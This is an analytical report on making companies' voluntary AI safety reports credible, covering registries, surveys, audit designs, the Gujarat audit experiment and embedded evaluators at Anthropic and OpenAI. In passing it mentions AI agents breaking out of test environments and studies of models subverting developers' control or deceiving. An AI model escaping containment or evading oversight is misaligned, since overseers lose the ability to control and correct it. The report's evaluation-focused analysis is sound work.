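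The hospital may not get a guaranteed level of accuracy from the supplier. According to Hamamoto, the Japanese guideline acknowledges that such a guarantee can be hard to give because the results depend on the underlying model and its training data. In such cases, it says a contract for technical help to improve quality is preferable. A buyer who can't get a guarantee has more reason to look closely at how the supplier tests its product.

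Buyers with little bargaining power are likely to depend most on a registry entry, and they are also the least able to check it. A large hospital can negotiate an individual contract, but a small clinic that subscribes online has to accept the supplier's standard terms. The guideline makes a similar distinction for officials. In principle, they may not put confidential information into a public cloud service that they use on standard terms alone, and they should consider an individual contract if they need more from the supplier. A small clinic may not have that option, so the public entry could be all the information it gets.

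Many companies may check less thoroughly than this. Research by the British Standards Institution (BSI), which writes standards and certifies companies, found that only a quarter of business leaders had a formal programme for governing AI. Just 28 per cent knew what data sources their AI models used, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Companies that know so little about the AI they already have probably don't question their suppliers very closely.

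### Do buyers want outside validation?

BSI also cites a finding by the research company FocalData that 67 per cent of business leaders would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. BSI sells such validation and publicised the figure when it launched three new assessment schemes for AI products. The figure may be right, but Biometric Update gives no sample size or question wording, and people readily agree that an extra check would increase their trust if the question doesn't mention the price of the check.

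The figure also measures trust, not purchases. A manager might trust a validated product more and still buy a cheaper one without validation. Data on actual decisions would be better evidence, such as the share of tenders that require a certificate, or whether certified products sell for more than similar uncertified ones.

The supply of outside checks is growing. DEKRA, SGS, TÜV SÜD and other testing companies offer services like BSI's, so they evidently expect customers. But part of this demand comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires a third-party assessment for some high-risk systems whether or not buyers want one.

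Filers see commercial value in the reports. Salesforce, a business software company, was among the first to file. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, an article on the OECD's website, its chief ethical and humane use officer argues that differences between national rules are a major obstacle to responsible use of AI (Goldman, 2026). In her view, companies need a common framework and language to explain how they make AI trustworthy.

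This makes some sense, since a company with customers in 20 countries would rather show them all one document than write 20. It also fits the University of Tokyo's interviews, in which companies that sell to other businesses said they wrote partly for clients. But Salesforce contributed to version 2.0 of the form and sells AI agents, so it has an interest in the framework's success. A filer's opinion also can't establish that customers choose suppliers on this basis. Filers could provide better evidence by counting how many customers ask for the report, or how often it replaces a customer's questionnaire.

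There is even less evidence on insurers and investors. Biometric Update writes that buyers, investors and insurers increasingly want third-party evidence, but does not attribute the claim to anyone. It is unclear whether any insurer has lowered a premium because of a registry entry, or whether any investor has required one. An insurer can ask its own questions on an application form and may be able to refuse a claim if the answers were false. A registry entry would add little beyond a second statement to compare with those answers.

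Some companies tell investors that they participate. When the Canadian software company OpenText (2026) announced that it had joined the Hiroshima framework, the press release included its stock symbols and the usual cautions for investors. OpenText evidently thought the news was worth telling investors, but the press release doesn't show that any investor acted on it.

### The public and companies that test their own AI

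Few members of the public are likely to read a registry, given that many respondents to the Brookings survey did not know the Hiroshima framework in detail. Most people depend on journalists, researchers and campaigners to read the reports for them. The Future of Life Institute, for example, counts filing a Hiroshima report as an indicator in its AI Safety Index. Someone who reads only a company's grade in a news story therefore relies slightly on the registry, probably without knowing that it exists.

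Polls give some idea of what the public thinks of companies that check themselves. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report on a nationally representative survey of American adults by the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on technology and national competitiveness. It asked who should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before release:

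| Who should run the tests | Share of American adults |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 72% |
| The government | 48% |
| Each company | 37% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. The 63 per cent who didn't choose company testing therefore didn't necessarily object to it, and the 37 per cent who did may have wanted independent tests as well. The article doesn't give the sample size or the full wording of the question, so finer distinctions are hard to draw. Still, far more respondents chose independent experts than any other option, including the government. An official listing may therefore reassure people less than a named independent tester would.

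Respondents judged rule-making differently. Vigers and Lall report that 54 per cent said the government should create rules for companies that develop AI, and 53 per cent said companies should work together on a shared set. Only 16 per cent said each company should be allowed to make its own. Americans seem fairly open to a common code that industry helps to write, as long as companies don't each set their own rules or do all the testing.

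The results of a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) are consistent with Gallup's. American adults most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to determine how very advanced AI is developed. Technology companies came fourth. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so its results deserve some caution.

Attitudes have probably not become more favourable to companies since then. Americans' views of AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, according to a survey by Gallup and Bentley University (Gallup, 2026). Young adults in particular became more sceptical, including about how businesses use AI. Over about the same period, people's use of AI and self-reported knowledge of it increased significantly, according to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026).

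In the earlier survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 31 per cent of all adults trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 46 per cent of people who used it. This could mean that using AI builds trust, in which case trust would grow as more people used it, or that people who already trusted AI were quicker to start using it. The 2026 results fit the second explanation better, although they come from two different surveys.

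All these polls measure opinions about AI and who should control or test it. Someone who wants independent experts to run the tests might still believe a company's report of its own tests, or might never have thought about whether to believe one.

### Mistaken endorsement and blanket distrust

Readers could wrongly take a listing on an official site to mean that the OECD or the Cloud Security Alliance approves of the company. They could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss all unverified reports as worthless, including the honest ones.

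Some companies present their listings in ways that make them easy to mistake for OECD approval. OpenText called the registry the "OECD Global Safe AI Reporting Framework" in the headline of its press release, although neither "global" nor "safe" is part of the registry's name. It described the registry as a way for organisations to "demonstrate alignment" with the G7 code, and didn't mention that the OECD does not check the substance of reports. A customer could easily conclude that the OECD had found OpenText's AI safe, though OpenText could defend its description because the OECD runs the registry and filers describe how they apply the code.

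When OpenText announced on 29 May 2026 that it had "joined", a day after version 2.0 of the form opened, there was probably no OpenText report to read. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications did not include the company in its list of 25 participants on 1 May, and the OECD published the reports it received from June onwards only in October. A customer impressed by the announcement would have been giving OpenText credit for a promise to report.

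Zensai's description of STAR as a third-party assessment carries the same risk. These examples can't show how many readers were misled, or how common the problem is, since accurate announcements attract less attention. The OECD's disclaimer about endorsement is on its own website, so customers who see only a press release or a logo will miss it.

Buyers could do lasting damage to a registry by mistakenly giving careful reports the same low weight as empty ones. Companies then have little reason to spend weeks on an honest account of their shortcomings. As more of them stop doing so, the reports get worse and come to deserve the low weight buyers gave them.

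There is only indirect evidence that readers already behave like this. Six in ten Americans distrust AI to make fair decisions, and the FocalData figure suggests that business leaders don't take companies' claims entirely at face value. But people who discount a claim may still partly believe it. In the experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, many players weren't suspicious enough when others stayed silent, although nobody in that game could lie.

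The evidence of mistaken endorsement is therefore better, but only on the companies' side. Both mistakes could also be common, among different readers. A purchasing manager who receives 50 questionnaires full of confident answers each year may ignore them all, while a customer who sees the OECD's name on a sales page may trust it completely.

In an experiment, researchers could show buyers a detailed or vague description of a company's safety testing. The description would carry no label, "listed by the OECD", the same listing with its disclaimer, or "independently audited". Researchers would then ask buyers how likely it was that the company had really run the tests. If buyers trusted the OECD listing nearly as much as the audit, they would be mistaking it for an endorsement. If they gave the detailed and vague descriptions the same low rating, honest filers would gain nothing for their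 effort.

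## What checks would make the reports more credible, and at what cost?

The keeper of a registry could make its entries more credible without auditing every company. The cheapest check is an archived copy of a web page, which costs almost nothing. The most expensive gives outside researchers desks inside the company. In between are several others, and they catch different faults:

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss | Who would pay |
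|---|---|---|---|
| Dated, frozen copies of evidence | Companies that later rewrite a page they linked to | Pages that were false from the start | The registry's keeper, a little |
| Separate fields for planned and working practices | Plans that read like current practice | A company that ticks the wrong box | Filers, in staff time |
| Confidential supporting documents | Claims with no record behind them | Forged or selective records, unless someone reads them | Filers, in staff time |
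| Random spot checks | Companies that exaggerate often | Most isolated false claims | The keeper, or all filers through a levy |
| Third-party audits | Gaps between a company's claims and its conduct | Skilful deception | Usually the company itself |
| Evaluators inside the company | Problems that show up in internal records and conversations | Whatever the company keeps from them | The company, or the evaluator's donors |

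### Dates, copies and plans

Some Hiroshima reports, such as Anthropic's from 2025, rely on live web pages that can change. The OECD could ask filers to upload a dated copy of every page they cite, and publish the copies beside the report.

A company could publish the hash of its test log on the day it files its report and keep the log secret. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If an inspector asks for the log two years later, a matching hash shows that nobody has altered it since the filing. The log could still have been false on that day, but the company would have had to forge it before knowing what anyone would ask.

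Separate fields for plans and current practice would remove the confusion between the two that Bogen and colleagues found in the first Hiroshima reports. For each practice, a filer would choose "in use since", "on trial since", "planned for" or "not planned", and give a date where one applies. Readers could then check plans against later reports. If a company plans independent testing for June 2027 and its 2028 report gives a later date, readers can see that it missed its target.

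### A claim that an inspector could check

A company could truthfully report "We red-team our models before release" after two engineers spent an afternoon attacking one model. Longer answers can be just as hard to check. One filer's answer on the OECD website lists metrics such as how often its systems' outputs are flagged and how performance differs between demographic groups, but gives no figures for them.

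An invented company with an invented model, Heron 2, could write this instead:

| Part | Entry | What an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Heron 2, version 2.3, released on 14 September 2026 | The technical record of the released version |
| Dates | 3 to 21 August on version 2.2; 1 to 4 September on version 2.3 | A log with the time and model version of each attempt |
| Testers | Six of our staff and four people from an outside firm, 400 hours in all, for a fixed fee | The contract, invoices and timesheets |
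| Scope | Requests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, in English and French. We did not test the model with software tools | The test plan, dated before testing began |
| Results | 31 of 1,200 attempts obtained harmful help (2.6%). After a fix, 4 of the same 1,200 did (0.3%), and so did 5 of 300 new attempts (1.7%) | The transcripts, and the rules for judging harm |
| Decision | Our head of safety approved the release on 9 September | Minutes of the meeting |

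The 300 new attempts matter most, because engineers can block the particular attacks they have already seen without making the model much safer. If the company had reported only the repeated attempts, readers would have concluded that the fix removed nearly nine-tenths of the problem. The new attempts succeeded about a third less often than the original ones, but five successes are too few to be confident that the fix helped at all.

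The entry also lists what the company did not test, so a customer who plans to connect Heron 2 to its email system knows what to ask. Neither the entry nor the documents can show whether more skilful testers would have got further.

A company that ran these tests already has nearly all of this information, so the entry should take an afternoon to write. Faking the entry would require forging a log, invoices and minutes that agree with one another, and a call to the outside firm could still expose the forgery.

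### Confidential documents and spot checks

Under its rules, the OECD can already request supporting information that it will not publish. It could also ask every company that files a report to list the documents that support its main claims, with a date and a hash for each. The companies would keep the documents, because a central store would be expensive to protect and an attractive target for theft.

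Making the list would catch some honest errors by itself. A manager who asks for the test log and finds that nobody has one will probably change the answer. A dishonest company could list documents that don't exist, though, so somebody has to ask to see a few of them.

Suppose each report contains 40 claims, and an inspector checks three at random from every report and always recognises a false one. A company with one false claim then has a 7.5 per cent chance of being caught, while a company with ten has a 59 per cent chance. Spot checks are therefore much better at catching companies that make many false claims than those that make only one. If the inspector instead picks the three at random from the ten claims that matter most to readers, a single false claim among those ten has a 30 per cent chance of being found.

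For the 60 reports on the OECD's list, this would mean 180 checks. At two working days each, they would take 360 days, less than two full-time inspectors would work in a year. The bigger obstacle is the OECD's policy of not assessing substance, which it would have to change unless another body did the checking. The penalty also matters, since by the earlier calculation even a 30 per cent risk of being caught deters a company only if it would lose more than about three times what it gains.

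### The Gujarat experiment

A full audit covers far more than three claims, but companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

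Under the existing system, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

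The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random for a new system, which ran for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (roughly $900), whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, on unannounced visits. Duflo and colleagues call these "backchecks".
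- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from better auditors.

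The plants also polluted less, so the audits improved more than the paperwork. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor, and auditors known for leniency would still attract clients if plants chose their own. The package also paid auditors more, with a new fee nearly double the old price, not counting the cost of the back-checks.

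A state office or registry operator could copy the design by randomly assigning AI auditors from an approved list, paying them from a central pool and sending a second team to repeat some of their work. These back-checks would be harder to interpret than those on chimney emissions, where two engineers should get similar readings, because two red teams may find different faults in the same model. A second team could still find out whether the auditor had read the logs and interviewed the staff. Under Illinois's audit requirement, developers will hire their own auditors, so there is neither random assignment nor a central pool.

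### What AI auditors can check now

The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits of leading AI developers differ mainly in time and access:

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal information; the company's written statements | Yes |
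| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and past incidents, staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, given investment |
| 3. High | Several years | All models in full, and any area of concern | No |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | The company's systems, computing hardware and governance | No |

A level 1 auditor could attack Heron 2 and see how it responds, but would depend largely on the company's account of its own testing. A level 2 auditor would rerun a sample of the company's tests to check that they happened as described. Most claims in the Hiroshima registry concern procedures, so an audit begins to verify them properly at level 2. Even then, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to find mistakes more readily than deliberate deception. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

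Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct audit can mislead. An auditor may examine a company's best-known product and miss a riskier model that only its staff use. The findings can also go out of date within days or weeks if the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. They want audit reports to state the conditions under which they hold and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

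Most companies in the two registries don't build frontier models, and narrower checks may suit them better. Biometric Update reports that BSI, the British standards body, announced three such checks on 14 October 2026. The first tests a finished application, such as a chatbot, for correct answers, factual consistency and toxic language. The second examines how a company manages the risks of a particular product, and can lead to a certificate. The third reviews high-risk biometric systems against the EU's AI Act, but only as a pilot, because BSI does not yet have the official designation needed to issue formal certificates.

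For the hospital that worries about invented drug names, the application test is much more relevant than the risk management certificate. Neither would confirm a supplier's whole registry entry. A registry could ask filers to name the scheme, the product and the date beside each claim an assessor has examined, so that one certificate doesn't seem to cover 40 answers.

Bad audits could leave readers worse off than no audits, because they give a company credibility it hasn't earned. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital rights group CDT, warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment may protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change much of what employers do.

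Several proposals would therefore check the auditors. The EU's AI Office is developing a way to score outside evaluators on their skills and their financial and managerial independence from the companies they assess. It discussed the plan with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October. The details may still change. In California, AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors through which people could also report misconduct. A register would make auditors easier to identify and complain about, but much of its information about their expertise would probably be self-reported. Brundage and colleagues want a stronger body that sets standards and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, as the United States has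 for auditors of company accounts.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments in several incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Among other things, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

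By early December both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed terms with evaluators. Three of the arrangements show how much the terms vary:

| Company and evaluator | Team and task | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six researchers, who assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; Anthropic can request removal of narrow categories, such as customer data |
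| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, who study whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Selected models, training data and records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | No results on models used only inside OpenAI; OpenAI can request redactions |

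Anthropic's agreement with METR, described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, comes closest to what Amodei proposed. It is also the most useful for judging a Hiroshima report, because METR can compare Anthropic's practices with its public claims and publish its findings. Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

OpenAI's first agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any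 substantive conversation. This rule would give an employee who knows that a registry entry is false good reason not to approach the team.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but Altman had already promised more. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The other two assessors are METR, which will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Their findings could matter a great deal for safety and still be of little help in judging whether OpenAI's Hiroshima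 report is accurate.

Transluce has negotiated the right to report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, and it will do so. This right is valuable because a published refusal gives readers a specific reason for suspicion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo can also explain the limits of its work.

OpenAI also wants assessors to give companies time to fix problems before publication, one of the seven principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But readers also need to know what the assessor found before the fix, or a company that had problems will seem to have had its safeguards in order all along.

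It is too early to judge the results, because Transluce's six weeks run from early December to about the middle of January 2027.

### Would companies still file?

A voluntary registry that demands too much may lose participants. In Gujarat, there was no statistically significant difference in participation between plants under the stricter audit system and those under the old one. In the first year, 70 per cent of plants under the new system submitted an audit, compared with 74 per cent under the old one, and in the second year the figures were 70 and 64 per cent. But those plants had a legal duty to submit, and the regulator could close them if they didn't, whereas any company can leave the Hiroshima registry without penalty.

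The keeper could avoid much of this problem by making the expensive checks optional and labelling each entry with the checks it has had, roughly as STAR for AI does with its levels. A company could still file an unverified report, and customers could ask why a large developer had stopped there. Losing some filers might be worthwhile if stricter checks kept out the weakest ones, as they may have done for BBBOnLine's privacy seal. But if a hospital's four suppliers all dropped out, the registry would be little help to it, even if the five remaining reports were excellent.

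### Who can afford it?

Small companies can manage dated copies and separate fields, but not months of auditing. Suppose, for illustration, that a registry with 60 filers wants ten audits a year at $200,000 each, or $2 million in total. An equal split would cost each company about $33,000, which is too much for a firm with five employees. If the ten largest filers paid $180,000 each, the other 50 would owe only $4,000 each. Paying auditors from a shared pool would also keep their fees from depending on their verdicts, as in Gujarat.

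Small firms that build on another company's model need less auditing of their own if the supplier's audit covers the model. They still have to test their own product, because the supplier's auditor never saw it. A cheap test of the finished product is probably a better use of their money than a certificate for their management system.

Some of the money is already available. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. For companies of this size, paying an auditor is easier than keeping the payment from influencing what the auditor finds.

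### Can auditors stay independent?

Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but a damning report could put its joint business with Anthropic at risk as well as its evaluation fee.

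An evaluator is more credible if it refuses payment, as Transluce has done, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. But an unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access, and may not get it again if its findings embarrass the company. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team, decides on requests for further access, and has yet to settle the details of a larger assessment planned for 2027. In Gujarat, the plants could not dismiss an auditor they disliked, and no AI company has yet accepted an equivalent rule.

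Until one does, disclosure and waiting periods can reduce the problem. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors publish their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These rules are worth having, but Gujarat's auditors worked under rotation and recertification rules and still falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of their readings.

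### Keeping secrets and finding enough auditors

Companies have good reasons to keep some of what auditors see confidential, such as details of a model's design or a method that defeats its safeguards. Financial auditors and prospective buyers of a business already handle confidential information under contract. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. The registry would then publish the auditor's conclusion but not the documents behind it.

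Redactions can also hide bad news, so the terms for making them matter. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Transluce will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic's narrow list of removable categories is better still, because METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

The shortage of auditors may be the hardest objection to answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that assessors lack common technical standards. METR alone is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier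 AI lab", and he expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

The inquiry into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face supports him. Three outside researchers had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. More auditors would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test.

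A registry can still verify a good deal with few auditors, because checking whether a company ran a test is much easier than judging how dangerous its model is. An inspector with ordinary auditing experience could compare Heron 2's test log with the invoices and the minutes of the release meeting. Specialists would then have more time to judge whether 1,200 attempts were enough.
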